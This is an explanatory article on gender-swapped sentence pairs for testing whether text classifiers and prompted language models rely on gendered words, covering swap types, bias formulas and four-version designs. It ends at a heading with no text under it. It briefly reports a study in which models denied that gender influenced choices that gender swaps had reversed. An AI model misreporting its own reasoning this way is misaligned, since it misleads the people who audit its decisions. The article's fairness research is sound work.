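# Gender-swapped sentence pairs for testing whether text classifiers rely on gendered words

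## What a gender-swapped pair is and what it can show

A gender-swapped pair consists of a sentence and a copy that differs only in its gendered words, the words that mark a person's gender by their meaning or form. In the copy, *she* becomes *he*, *wife* becomes *husband*, and *Mrs* becomes *Mr*. This is a kind of minimal pair, which is two sentences that differ only in the words being tested. Researchers run both sentences through a text classifier and compare the outputs. If the outputs differ on a task where gender should not matter, the classifier may be relying on the gendered words.

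A text classifier assigns a label or a score to a text. It might flag abusive comments, sort reviews into positive and negative, or predict a person's profession from a short biography. Many classifiers are small models trained for a single task. Others are general language models given a prompt that contains the text and an instruction to choose a label.

### How a classifier comes to rely on gendered words

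Training adjusts a classifier's parameters until its average error on examples labelled by people is small. This procedure does not separate the words that make a tweet sexist from words that merely appear often in sexist tweets. In *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, Park, Shin and Fung (2018) trained classifiers on about 18,000 tweets, a third of them labelled sexist, which earlier researchers had collected by searching for terms such as "feminazi". The sentence "You are a good woman" was classified as sexist. Park and colleagues attribute this to the data, because women appear often in the sexist tweets and there are too few harmless tweets about women to offset them. Classifiers of the same designs, trained on 60,000 tweets from a larger and more systematic collection of abuse, treated male and female words almost alike, which fits that explanation.

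How strongly a classifier relies on gender also depends on how well the rest of the text separates the classes. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to tell a mostly male profession from a mostly female one using biographies. The input had no separate entry for gender, only the text, including names and pronouns. In the two training sets, 99% and 80% of the people had the gender typical of their profession, while in the test set nobody did. Ordinary training gave a mean accuracy of 43% over ten pairs of professions, below the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy was only 8.4% for attorney against paralegal, where the biographies are much alike, but 77.3% for rapper against paralegal. The researchers had also deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the training examples to make the job vocabulary less reliable, so these results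 show how strong the reliance on gender can be, not how common it is.

### Why ordinary accuracy does not reveal it

Developers normally measure accuracy on labelled data that they held back from training. The held-back texts come from the same source as the training texts and contain the same coincidental correlations. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020) gives this as the reason such correlations often don't lower measured accuracy. For example, if most tweets that mention women in a collection are sexist, a classifier that treats *woman* as a sign of sexism will usually be right on that collection.

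One of the classifiers that Park and colleagues trained had an AUC of .906 on held-back tweets. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so .5 is chance.) Its AUC was .635 on 576 pairs of short template sentences that were identical except for a gendered word. Some of that drop may be due to how little the templates resemble tweets. The errors on harmless sentences are better evidence that the classifier relied on gendered words. The share it wrongly flagged differed by about 26 percentage points between the male and female versions, which the templates' odd style cannot explain because both versions have it.

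Newer studies also find uneven errors in classifiers with good average scores. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) report a toxicity classifier, built on the language model BERT, with 92.6% accuracy overall. When they divided the comments by label and by the identity group mentioned, accuracy in the worst subset was 59.0%. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four prompted language models as hate-speech classifiers. All four exceeded 0.95 in balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on hateful and harmless texts), but two missed hateful sentences about women more often than the same sentences about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. Wang and Song swapped *women* for groups such as Muslims or immigrants, not for men, but the test works the same way as a gender-swapped pair.

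Counting how often gendered words occur with each label in the training data shows an association that a given model may or may not have learned. Ravuru and Srivastava found one wording pattern that multiplied the odds of a label by ten in the training data, but when they edited the pattern out of test sentences, they found that neither of the two models they examined depended on it.

Asking a model whether gender influenced its decision is also unreliable. In *Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?*, Liu, Yu and Liu (2026) had seven language models choose between two courses of action in a dilemma and state whether gender had influenced the choice. Swapping the genders of the two people involved reversed 8.1% of the choices on average, and the models often answered "No Influence" in those cases.

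### The matched pair

A classifier that scores customers' emails for urgency from 0 to 1 might give "She has not received the parcel" a score of 0.58 and its gender-swapped copy, "He has not received the parcel", a score of 0.66. The sentences differ only in the pronoun, so if the classifier always gives the same text the same score, the difference of 0.08 comes from changing that word.

Ordinary texts about women and ordinary texts about men differ in much besides gender, so comparing them would not support that conclusion. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018) found that in OntoNotes, a large annotated collection of English texts, mentions of men were more than twice as likely as mentions of women to contain a job title. A classifier that responded only to job titles would score the two sets of texts differently without using gender.

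The parcel sentence is about one person, so there is only one way to swap it. When a sentence mentions a second person, the tester has to choose between two swaps that test different things. A subject-only swap changes only the words for the sentence's subject, while a full swap exchanges every gendered word.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, gave the idea a general form. They call the edit an intervention, written c. Applied to a sentence i, it produces the matched pair (i, c(i)), that is, the original and its edited copy. Applied to each sentence of a collection, it produces a set of pairs D. A scoring function s gives every text a number, and the score bias is the average difference over the set:

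B_s(D) = mean of s(a) − s(b), over all pairs (a, b) in D

Here *a* is the original and *b* is the copy. The parcel pair contributes 0.58 − 0.66 = −0.08. The sign depends on which version counts as the original. Lu and colleagues start from sentences with *he*, so in their results a positive number means a higher score for the male version.

Lu and colleagues illustrate this with a language model, using the log probability of the next word as the score. After "He is a", the word *doctor* scores −9.72, and after "She is a" it scores −9.77, a difference of 0.05 in favour of *he*. For *nurse* the scores are −8.99 and −8.97, a difference of −0.02. These differences have opposite signs, so they partly cancel when averaged, giving 0.015. To summarise many occupations, they therefore average the absolute values of the differences, which gives 0.035 here. The same formula works for a classifier if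 s is the probability it assigns to a label. The intervention can be any edit, not only a gender swap, and what the number means depends entirely on what the edit changed.

The same edit is also used in training. Counterfactual data augmentation, a term from Lu and colleagues, adds an edited copy of each training example under the original's label, so that gendered words stop predicting the label. In one system they tested, this cut the measured bias from 3.00 to 1.03 and left accuracy about the same. *Rewriting History* (2025) reports less gender bias in language models after pronouns were swapped in training documents that mention stereotyped professions, and *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) applies a fixed list of word swaps to models' responses. Unlike a test, which only measures the classifier, training on edited copies changes it. A clumsy copy among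 thousands of training examples may do little damage, but every faulty pair in a test affects the result directly.

### Origins and present use

Gender-swapped pairs became a standard tool in 2018, first for testing systems that resolve coreference, which means identifying expressions that refer to the same person, as *Mrs Clark* and *she* may. In April 2018, Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues published *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, which introduced 120 sentence templates called Winogender schemas. Each has a person named by occupation, a second person, and a pronoun that refers to one of them. In one, a paramedic performs CPR on a passenger although she (or he) knows it is too late. Changing the pronoun's gender should not change whom it refers to, yet a rule-based system gave different answers for 68% of the male–female pairs, a statistical system for 28% and a neural one for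 13%. Zhao and colleagues independently published a similar set, called WinoBias, the same month. Lu and colleagues followed in July with their definitions, which cover language models as well as coreference. Earlier work had also compared sentences in this way. Park and colleagues, for instance, took their template method from work on toxic comments that Lucas Dixon and others published in 2017.

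Today the classifier under test is often a prompted language model. *Unequal Verdicts* (2026) tests language models as fake-news detectors on male and female variants of the same statements. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) tests them on emergency-department triage, changing the patient's gender and first name while keeping the complaint, vital signs and medical history fixed. With a prompted model, the instruction around the text must be identical for both members of the pair. The model may also give different answers to the same prompt on different runs, which the reasoning about the parcel sentence did not account for.

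### What a difference establishes

When the two members of a pair receive reliably different outputs, the comparison shows only that the output depends on the edit. Concluding that it depends on gender requires more evidence, because language models respond to all sorts of small changes in wording. Replacing *he* with *she* changes the gender, but it also introduces a word with a different frequency and different typical neighbours. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, exchanged the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they instead kept the gender and paraphrased one sentence in each question, the model changed its answer to 14.1% of them, a rate they could not distinguish statistically from the first. Testers therefore need a paraphrase baseline, which measures how much the output changes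 under rewording that keeps the meaning.

A gender effect can remain after that comparison even when the model's decisions hardly change. Yang and colleagues also had the language model Qwen3-32B decide whether biographies described a professor or a nurse. Swapping a biography to female lowered the log-odds of *professor* by about half a unit, far more consistently than expected by chance. But the shift was tiny compared with the usual spread of the model's scores, and the share of labels that changed was only 0.7 percentage points higher than with paraphrasing.

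Whether reliance on gender is wrong depends on the task. *EQUITRIAGE* excludes 22 patient descriptions from its pairs because they concern pregnancy or complaints such as those of the prostate or ovaries, and a swapped copy would describe an implausible patient. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018) uses the term "asymmetric counterfactuals" for swaps that may change the correct label. In its example, which concerns race, a harmless comment about "black power" is more likely to become toxic when the phrase is changed to "white power".

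Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, raise a deeper objection. They argue that much of what people describe as an effect of sex is part of what makes up sex as a social status, so one cannot ask what would happen if sex alone were different. In their view, judging whether something is discriminatory requires an account of what the category means in that setting. The objection does not affect how a pair test calculates the score difference, but it means that the difference alone cannot establish unfairness.

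Finding no difference is less conclusive than finding one. Rudinger and colleagues say their schemas can demonstrate gender bias in a system but cannot prove its absence, and the results of Zhao and colleagues show why. On WinoBias, whose sentences offer few clues besides gender, their three systems scored an average of 21.1 points higher on F1 (a combined measure of precision and recall) when the pronoun matched the occupation's stereotype than when it did not. When they swapped the genders throughout a set of ordinary OntoNotes documents, F1 fell only from 66.4 to 65.9 for one of those systems and from 61.3 to 60.3 for another, so a tester who used only those documents would have seen almost no difference.

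## Changing only the subject or changing every gendered word

The sentence "Mrs Clark told her husband that she had hired his sister" has six gendered words. *Mrs*, *her* and *she* refer to Mrs Clark, *husband* and *his* refer to her husband, and *sister* refers to a third person. A subject-only swap changes the three words that refer to Mrs Clark, and a full swap changes all six.

### How to make each swap

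For a subject-only swap, the tester:

1. decides which person is the subject;
2. finds every expression that refers to that person, including titles, nouns and pronouns;
3. replaces the gendered word in each of those expressions with its counterpart;
4. leaves the words for everyone else alone.

The result is "Mr Clark told his husband that he had hired his sister." *Husband* stays because it refers to the man Mrs Clark is married to, even though many readers will take the word as a sign that the husband's spouse is a woman. *The Arabic Parallel Gender Corpus 2.0* (2021), a collection of Arabic sentences with rewritten versions in other genders, treats the word the same way. Its annotators marked the listener in "you are my husband" as masculine and the speaker's gender as ambiguous.

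For a full swap, the tester:

1. marks every gendered word in the sentence;
2. looks up the counterpart of each in a swap list, which is a dictionary of word pairs;
3. makes all the replacements in a single pass.

This gives "Mr Clark told his wife that he had hired her brother." The single pass matters because a program that first changed every *he* to *she*, and then every *she* to *he*, would turn them all into *he*. The program in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* replaces all the words at once, so "men and women" becomes "women and men", and running it again restores the original text. *Matriarchy Classics* (2026) applies a full swap to whole novels and leaves every other word unchanged.

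A subject-only swap requires the tester to know which person each pronoun refers to. In "Mrs Clark told her sister that she had won", *she* could be either woman. If Mrs Clark won, the subject-only copy is "Mr Clark told his sister that he had won". If her sister won, it is "Mr Clark told his sister that she had won". A full swap does not require this knowledge, because "Mr Clark told his brother that he had won" keeps the ambiguity. The tester may still need to decide whether *her* becomes *his* or *him*.

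Subject-only swaps are harder to automate because a program must work out which gendered words refer to the subject. In *Evaluating Gender Bias of LLMs in Making Morality Judgements*, Bajaj, Lei and colleagues (2024) asked a language model to change the gender of the main character in short stories, but it sometimes changed everyone's. Programs that analysed the grammar could not reliably identify the main character in stories with more than one person, so three people corrected the stories by hand. In *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022) collected 98,583 human rewrites in which one person's gender, race or age changes, and trained a model to produce more. The rewrites leave words such as *surgeon* and *pink* unchanged because they are only statistically associated with gender.

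### Pronouns that no longer fit

A careless swap changes only the phrase that names the subject. Here that would give "Mr Clark told her husband that she had hired his sister." *Her* and *she* now seem to refer to a woman the sentence has not mentioned, so Mr Clark is telling that woman's husband about something she did. If a classifier scores this copy differently, the cause may be the change in events.

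A classifier built on a language model may also respond to a mismatch between noun and pronoun, because such models learn which pronoun usually follows a given noun. Veloso and Schütze (2026) test this in *GKnow* with unfinished sentences such as "The woman is nice, isn't", where the expected next word is *she*.

Even a correct subject-only swap can make a sentence less clear. In the original, *she* must refer to Mrs Clark and *his* to her husband, unless they refer to people the sentence doesn't mention. In "Mr Clark told his husband that he had hired his sister", either man may have done the hiring, and the sister may be either man's. The full swap avoids this because *he* must refer to Mr Clark and *her* to his wife.

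One of the rewrites that Qian and colleagues collected is based on a passage about Queen Victoria before her marriage to Albert. The annotator changed her to King Victor, changed the words that refer to her, and left Albert male. The rewritten passage mentions "the future role he would have to play as his husband", where *he* refers to Albert and *his* to Victor, but only the context shows which is which.

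Emami, Trichelair and colleagues (2018), in *The KNOWREF Coreference Corpus*, made pronouns ambiguous on purpose so that a system could not resolve them by matching genders. In sentences like "Warren tries to apologize to Rose, but she refuses to accept", they changed Warren to Wanda. Readers can still tell that Rose refuses, because the person who receives an apology is the one who can refuse it. Many sentences give fewer clues. Six annotators looked at 2,000 sentences in which both people had the same gender, and at least five of them agreed on the referent in 1,269. The researchers discarded the rest, some of which were unintelligible or had no suitable referent.

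The effect is reversed when both people in the original sentence have the same gender. Changing the gender of one makes it clearer whom each pronoun refers to, so the copy is easier to understand than the original.

In a coreference test, changing only some of the gendered words would change the difficulty of the task along with the gender. For *Counter-GAP*, Xie, Kocijan and colleagues (2023) took passages from novels with two men's names, two women's names and a pronoun that could refer to either person of its gender. They therefore replaced every gendered word and exchanged the men's names with the women's, so the pronoun still had two candidates. They also made a control copy in which the two men traded names and the two women traded names, with no change of gender. The control measures how often a system's answers change merely because the names have moved. On 1,002 sets of four passages,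 all four systems switched between right and wrong answers more often across genders than in the control.

### One-gender versions

Testers can also make all the gendered words feminine in one copy and all of them masculine in another, whatever they were before. They then compare the two copies with each other. For the Mrs Clark sentence, the possible versions are:

| Version | Sentence | Words changed |
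|---|---|---|
| Original | Mrs Clark told her husband that she had hired his sister. | 0 |
| Subject-only swap | Mr Clark told his husband that he had hired his sister. | 3 |
| Full swap | Mr Clark told his wife that he had hired her brother. | 6 |
| All feminine | Mrs Clark told her wife that she had hired her sister. | 2 |
| All masculine | Mr Clark told his husband that he had hired his brother. | 4 |

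The two one-gender versions differ from each other in all six gendered words. Both make the couple same-sex and the pronouns ambiguous, so these side effects are much the same on both sides of the comparison. However, neither version matches the original, and readers can't tell from them who was originally a man and who was a woman.

One-gender versions are convenient for texts that mention many people and are not mainly about any of them. Jentzsch and Turan (2023), in *Gender Bias in BERT*, made them from film reviews, which mix actors, directors and characters, and compared the sentiment scores of the two versions. Their swap lists ranged from five pairs of pronouns to 341 word pairs. A pronoun-only list causes the mismatch described above. It would turn the Mrs Clark sentence into "Mrs Clark told his husband that he had hired his sister", in which *Mrs* and the pronouns disagree.

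### What "subject" can mean

The subject in a subject-only swap may be the grammatical subject of the sentence, the person the text is about, or the person the classifier is judging. These are often the same person, but they can all be different. Suppose a profile of Mr Cole's mother contains the passive sentence "Mr Cole was insulted by his sister." The grammatical subject is Mr Cole, the text is about his mother, and a classifier that decides whether someone behaved abusively is judging his sister.

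These readings lead to different swaps. Changing the grammatical subject gives "Ms Cole was insulted by her sister", while changing the person accused gives "Mr Cole was insulted by his brother". The grammatical subject does not reliably identify the person accused, because the active sentence "His sister insulted Mr Cole" describes the same event with a different subject. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) explain in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* that the grammatical subject performs the action in an active sentence but undergoes it in a passive one.

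When a classifier judges a person, the natural choice of subject is the person the label concerns, who may be the writer. In *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) had models decide whether the writer of an online post was at fault in a quarrel, so the subject was the *I* of the post. Jentzsch and Turan instead tested the gender of the people mentioned in a review and ignored the reviewer's.

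The procedure of Qian and colleagues randomly selects one word that marks gender, race or age and rewrites the text to change that attribute for the person the word refers to. They judge a classifier by the share of its predictions that change afterwards. This is a vaguer measure than one based on changing only the person being judged, because it also counts predictions that change when someone else in the text is changed.

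### What each swap measures

Take a text with two people, the subject and one other. Let *s* be 1 if the subject is female and 0 if male, and let *o* be 1 if the other person is female and 0 if male. The classifier's score for any version of the text is then

score = a + b·s + c·o + d·s·o

Here *a* is the score when both people are male, *b* is the effect of making only the subject female, and *c* is the effect of making only the other person female. The last term, *d*, is the difference between the score when both are female and the sum *a* + *b* + *c*. The formula fits any classifier's scores exactly, however the classifier works, because it has four numbers to describe four versions of the sentence.

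In a subject-only swap, *o* stays the same. Subtracting the score with a male subject from the score with a female subject gives

(a + b + c·o + d·o) − (a + c·o) = b + d·o

The result is *b* when the other person is a man and *b + d* when that person is a woman. The effect *c* cancels because the other person's gender does not change.

In a full swap, both values change. If the two people differ in gender, the version with a female subject has a male other person and the version with a male subject has a female one, so the difference is

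(a + b) − (a + c) = b − c

If the two people share a gender, the swap turns two men into two women or the reverse:

(a + b + c + d) − a = b + c + d

A pair of one-gender versions also gives b + c + d, whatever the genders in the original.

So a full swap of a woman and a man measures how much more the subject's gender matters than the other person's, not the effect of the subject's gender alone. Suppose a classifier adds 0.05 to a complaint's urgency score for each woman involved. Then *b* and *c* are both 0.05 and *d* is 0. The full swap gives a difference of 0 when the two people have different genders and 0.10 when they have the same gender, while the subject-only swap gives 0.05 in both cases. If a tester averaged full-swap results over a collection containing both kinds of text, the average would depend on the proportion of each.

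If a sentence mentions a third person, the formula needs more terms and the full set has eight versions. In the Mrs Clark sentence, the effect of the full swap also includes any effect of changing the sister to a brother.

*Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), which tests language models on medical triage, states that its aim is to invert the patient's gender, but it prompts the rewriting model to exchange all male and female indicators, including *mother* with *father* and *wife* with *husband*. This can change the genders of other people in the record too. It makes no difference if the patient is the only person mentioned, as in the paper's example of a 66-year-old man after a hip operation. But a record that a male patient's mother had breast cancer would become a record that a female patient's father had it, which is a different and much rarer medical fact.

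### Pairs made of the same words

The full swap of "The woman thanked the man" is "The man thanked the woman," which contains exactly the same words. Some simple classifiers ignore word order and add up a weight for each word, so they must give both sentences the same score. A classifier of this kind that had learned to treat *woman* as a sign of sexism would flag both, and the pair would show no difference. In the formula, *b* and *c* are equal, so they cancel.

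The subject-only swap would expose such a classifier, because "The man thanked the man" no longer contains *woman*. But the copy is awkward, because a writer would normally say "another man". Adding *another* would introduce a second change.

A full swap can change more words in a longer sentence. In the Mrs Clark sentence, *her* and *his* swap positions, but *Mrs*, *husband*, *she* and *sister* are replaced by *Mr*, *wife*, *he* and *brother*. A classifier that ignores word order can therefore give the two sentences different scores.

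Most current classifiers take word order into account, but some make little use of it. *Out of Order* (2020) reports that shuffling the words of short movie-review sentences left 84% of correct sentiment predictions unchanged. Sentiment often depends on a single word such as *thrilling*, so the figure may be lower for other tasks.

Denning and colleagues looked for a similar weakness inside four language models. They took 94 sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author", reversed the roles in one copy, put another copy into the passive without changing its meaning, and measured how similar the models' internal representations of the sentences were. Overall similarity depended on grammatical structure, not on whether the roles had been reversed, although some components of the models did represent who did what. The models were fairly small, and none had been trained further on human preferences,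 so the results may not carry over to current chatbots. If a model does represent roles weakly, a small difference after a full swap may mean only that the model barely distinguishes who did what.

A full swap is still the right test when the task is to compare two people. Levy, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Gender Bias in Decision-Making with Large Language Models*, described disagreements between spouses and asked thirteen models which spouse was right. In one scenario, the first spouse wants private school for the children and the second wants public school. The models may prefer one of these positions whoever holds it. Swapping the woman's and man's names doesn't change that preference, so the researchers remove it by subtracting one result from the other.

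The score is −1 when the model chooses the first spouse and 1 when it chooses the second. For GPT-4o, swapping the names changed the average score by 0.386 in favour of women. Each reversed decision changes the score by 2, so a spouse in a given role was judged to be in the right about 19 percentage points more often when that spouse was the woman. A decision for one spouse is a decision against the other, so *b − c* is the quantity of interest here.

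### When a swap changes the relationship

The subject-only copy of the Mrs Clark sentence describes two men married to each other. If a classifier scores it differently from the original, it may be responding to Mr Clark's gender or to the same-sex marriage. The full swap still describes a man and a woman married to each other.

Bajaj and colleagues ran into this problem with a story about a first date, in which Billy tells Beatrice that he shaves his armpits every day. When they changed Billy to a woman but kept Beatrice a woman, the models tended to base their moral judgement on the characters' apparent homosexuality. The researchers then changed both characters. In other stories they changed only the main character, so their 908 pairs contain both kinds of swap, and the overall rate of changed judgements does not measure the effect of either kind alone.

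Sharma and colleagues used a compromise for partners who were not part of the quarrel. If a post's author becomes a woman, her wife or girlfriend becomes a husband or boyfriend, while children, friends and bystanders keep their genders. This keeps the couple different-sex, but the author's gender never changes without the partner's. When the quarrel was with the partner, they set the two genders independently, which produced same-sex couples. To see how much the handling of partners mattered, they repeated the analysis on 6,855 posts about other relationships, and most of the gender effects remained.

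Suppose a classifier scores a sentence *g* higher when its subject is female than when its subject is male, and adds a relationship effect, *e*, whenever the two people in the sentence share a gender. If the other person is a man, the version with a female subject scores *g − e* higher than the version with a male subject, because only the male version gets the added *e*. If the other person is a woman, the female version gets the added *e* instead, and the difference is *g + e*. Averaging the two differences gives *g*, without the relationship effect. A tester who starts with only mixed-gender couples and changes only the wives will always get *g − e*.

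### The four-version design

A tester can measure all the terms by writing each text in all four combinations of the two people's genders. The tester then subtracts scores to find *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and can calculate the effect of both swaps from the same data. *The Shared Task on Gender Rewriting* (2022), a contest for programs that change gender in Arabic sentences, arranges its texts this way, with separate versions for each combination of the speaker's and the listener's gender.

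Prama, Fudolig and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection*, applied the design to 475 posts from a forum for relationship advice. Each post involved exactly two people, one of whom the researchers identified as the victim and the other as the perpetrator. They asked four language models whether the post described violence or abuse by a partner. Two of the models gave these percentages of "yes" answers:

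| Victim | Perpetrator | Llama 4 | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | Man | 36.29 | 19.92 |
| Woman | Man | 31.08 | 19.71 |
| Man | Woman | 30.59 | 16.35 |
| Woman | Woman | 40.08 | 16.14 |

If the victim is the subject, a full swap of a mixed couple compares the second row with the third. For Llama 4 the difference is only 0.5 percentage points, even though making only the victim female lowers the rate by 5.2 points when the perpetrator is a man and raises it by 9.5 points when the perpetrator is a woman. In the formula, *b* is −5.2, *c* is −5.7 and *d* is 14.7. The full swap measures *b* − *c*, so *b* and *c* nearly cancel.

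Grok 3 shows the opposite pattern. Making only the victim female lowers the rate by only 0.2 points, whether the perpetrator is a man or a woman. The full swap changes it by 3.4 points, nearly all of which comes from the perpetrator's gender. A tester who swapped only the subject would have missed the effect in Grok 3, and one who used only full swaps of mixed couples would have missed the larger effects in Llama 4.

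The design separates the terms but does not settle how to interpret them. Llama 4's large value of *d* may mean that the effect of the victim's gender depends on the perpetrator's, or equally that the model outputs "yes" more often for same-sex couples. With two people and two genders, both interpretations describe the same four numbers. Under the second, a same-sex couple adds about 7.4 points and a female victim adds about 2.1. Prama and colleagues conclude that men abused by women need stronger evidence before the models recognise the abuse. Grok 3's results fit that conclusion, but Llama 4 output "yes" almost as rarely for women abused by men as for men abused by women.

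If rewriting leaves awkward phrases that affect the answers, *d* will also include part of that effect. Of the 475 original posts, 430 were about mixed couples, so nearly all the same-sex versions are rewritten, while almost half of the mixed versions are originals.

Researchers usually estimate the terms with a regression. Prama and colleagues and Sharma and colleagues both use the formula above, with the log-odds of a "yes" or "at fault" answer as the score and a separate starting level for each post. The value of *d* depends on the scale. If being female multiplies the odds by a constant factor for each person, *d* is 0 in log-odds but generally not in percentages.

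The design also doesn't ensure that the two people's genders are equally visible. Sharma and colleagues quote a post by a man whose boyfriend leaves used contact lenses on the floor. The author's gender appears once, in "28m", while fourteen words mark the boyfriend's. Such differences in the number of words changed may partly explain their finding that the other person's gender affected verdicts more than the author's.

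| Question | Swap to use | What it holds fixed | What it confounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the gender of the person being judged change the output? | Subject-only swap | The words for everyone else | The person's gender with the type of relationship and the clarity of the pronouns |
| Does the output change when a woman and a man exchange roles? | Full swap | The type of relationship and the gender clues in the pronouns | The effects of the two people's genders, which can cancel |
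| Does a text about women get a different output from the same text about men? | One-gender versions | Everything except the gendered words | The effects of all the people mentioned |
| Whose gender matters, and does it depend on the other person's? | Four-version design | The events and the roles | A dependence between the two genders with an effect of same-gender pairs |

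## Choosing the sentences and deciding what label the swapped copy should get

Testers can write their own sentences, sample texts from the classifier's data, or take natural text from elsewhere, such as novels. The choice affects how closely the test resembles the classifier's actual use and how easily testers can decide what label each swapped copy should get.

### Templates

A template is a sentence with blanks, such as "The situation makes ___ feel ___", which a program fills with *her* or *him* and with an emotion. A few templates produce thousands of sentences with almost no effort. Because the tester writes the words around the blanks, they know the correct label and can keep the rest of the sentence from depending on gender. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* uses templates for this reason. In its templates, all the evidence of toxicity is in the surrounding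 words, so both sentences in a pair should get the same label.

A template with two blanks for people, such as "___ interrupted ___ at the meeting", can be filled with all four combinations of genders, and no program has to work out whom each word refers to.

The main weakness of templates is that they don't resemble real texts. Sobhani and Delany (2024), in *Towards Fairer NLP Models*, trained classifiers on three collections of offensive and harmless posts. The classifiers' accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 82.7%, 93.0% and 80.8% on held-back posts, but 68.6%, 73.0% and 78.5% on 1,480 template sentences of the kind Park and colleagues used. Comparing the two sentences in a pair is still valid, but a classifier may rely on gendered words more, or less, in unfamiliar sentences than in the posts it normally handles.

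Results also depend on a template's wording. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, wrote 40 rewordings of seven sentiment templates, keeping roughly the same meaning. For example, "The situation makes ___ feel ___" became "___ is feeling ___ due to the situation." They tested whether a sentiment classifier scored the male or the female sentences significantly higher. For 13 of the 40 rewordings, the result differed from the original template's. In 12 of these, a significant difference appeared or disappeared, which can happen when the effect changes only slightly. In the other one, the direction of the difference reversed.

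They found a larger change in a task where a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another. The correct label was always "neutral", meaning the second sentence might or might not be true. The share of "neutral" labels was 11.4 percentage points lower for female words than for male ones with an active template, but 17.5 points higher with a passive version. A tester who uses templates therefore needs many phrasings of each idea.

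Templates also cause problems when they state something that writers usually leave out. In *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026) inserted racial labels into templates, giving sentences such as "A White cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons". They trained ten language models to classify sentiment. On one of the three template sets, most of the models mislabelled neutral and positive sentences as negative more often when the racial label was *White* than they did on average across the racial groups. Prompted models showed a similar pattern.

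Kohankhaki and colleagues doubt that the models are biased against white people. They suggest the cause is markedness, the habit of naming a characteristic only when it departs from an assumed default. American writers often mention that someone is Black but seldom that someone is white, so "White cartoonist" is an unusual phrase. This explanation is still a hypothesis. The experiments did not cover gender, but the researchers give the example of people writing "female CEO" for a woman and just "CEO" for a man. Swapping "female CEO" for "male CEO" would then replace a common phrase with a rare one. Swapping *she* for *he* carries less of this risk because English writers use both pronouns routinely.

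An earlier version of the work, *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models* (2024), suggests taking group membership from records or people's own statements instead of adding words to the text. This avoids the odd phrases but gives up the matched pair.

### Sampling from the classifier's own data

Texts from the classifier's own data have the right style and usually come with labels. The tester has to find the ones that mention a woman or a man, and Sobhani and Delany describe two ways to do this.

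Identity term sampling counts the male and female words from a fixed list that appear in a text, and assigns the text the gender with the higher count. It leaves out texts where the counts are equal. Identity term pattern extraction analyses the grammar of each sentence and checks nine patterns in a fixed order, starting with the subject. The first pattern that contains a gendered word determines the sentence's gender, and a longer text gets the gender of most of its sentences.

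Their example is a sentence in which "the pioneering female CEO" presents her strategy despite criticism from some men. Pattern extraction finds *female* in the subject, assigns the sentence to women and stops. Term sampling finds four female words (*female* and three uses of *her*) and one male word (*men*), so it also assigns the sentence to women.

On six datasets that already recorded gender, pattern extraction assigned a gender to 50% to 96% of the texts, and 82% to 99.6% of these assignments were correct. Term sampling covered fewer texts with similar accuracy. Neither method recognises names, which is probably why both covered only about half of a set of conversations about people with Wikipedia biographies.

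How a method treats ties affects the choice between swaps. Term sampling discards "The woman thanked the man" because it has one word of each gender, but the two swaps differ on this kind of sentence. Pattern extraction keeps it because its subject is a woman.

Sobhani and Delany compared texts about women with different texts about men, not with swapped copies. In one collection of tweets, the classifier correctly identified harmless tweets about women 8.6 percentage points less often than harmless tweets about men. Some of that gap may exist because the harmless tweets about women were harder to classify. A tester can rule this out by comparing each sampled text with a swapped copy of itself.

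### Counter-GAP, a set built from novels

A tester can also use published text, but if the male and female passages aren't matched, the measured accuracy gap can depend on the source. Xie and colleagues built Counter-GAP, a set of passages from novels, to test coreference. One system was 5.3 percentage points more accurate on male pronouns than on female ones in an earlier set of Wikipedia passages, but 3.2 points less accurate on male pronouns in the original passages from the novels. With the swapped copies added, so that every passage appeared in both genders, it was 1.9 points more accurate on male pronouns.

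They began with 2,585 passages from 1,575 books. They expanded each passage into a group of four by adding the control copy, in which names move but genders stay the same, and two full swaps, which pair the men's names with the women's in the two possible ways.

Three annotators read each of the resulting 10,340 passages and marked the name that the pronoun referred to. The researchers rejected a rewrite if it contradicted common knowledge, for example by giving a historical person the opposite gender, or if the swap changed the meaning, so that the pronoun referred to someone else or its referent became unclear. To catch the first problem, the instructions asked annotators to report passages in which, for example, a man gives birth.

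The researchers discarded the whole group if the majority labels for its four passages disagreed. Labels agree when the pronoun refers to the person in the same position in each passage, even if that person's name changes. In one original, Maria says that Julia likes Herbert, and Tom tells Maria to mind her own business. In one of the swapped copies, Maria takes Tom's place, so *she* should refer to Maria where *he* referred to Tom in the original.

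This strict rule discards the whole group because the test compares the passages in a group with each other, and a single passage with a different correct answer would make a perfect system look inconsistent. It also catches some errors by the program that guessed the gender of each name.

The researchers then removed groups that mentioned real people and randomly dropped others to balance the originals by gender. This left 1,002 groups, or 4,008 passages. They compared the four systems' accuracy on passages with the original gender and with the swapped gender. The difference was at most 0.6 percentage points for each system and never statistically significant, so swapping had not made the passages noticeably harder. About half of the passages come from historical fiction and may not reflect how people write now.

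### Sentences to leave out

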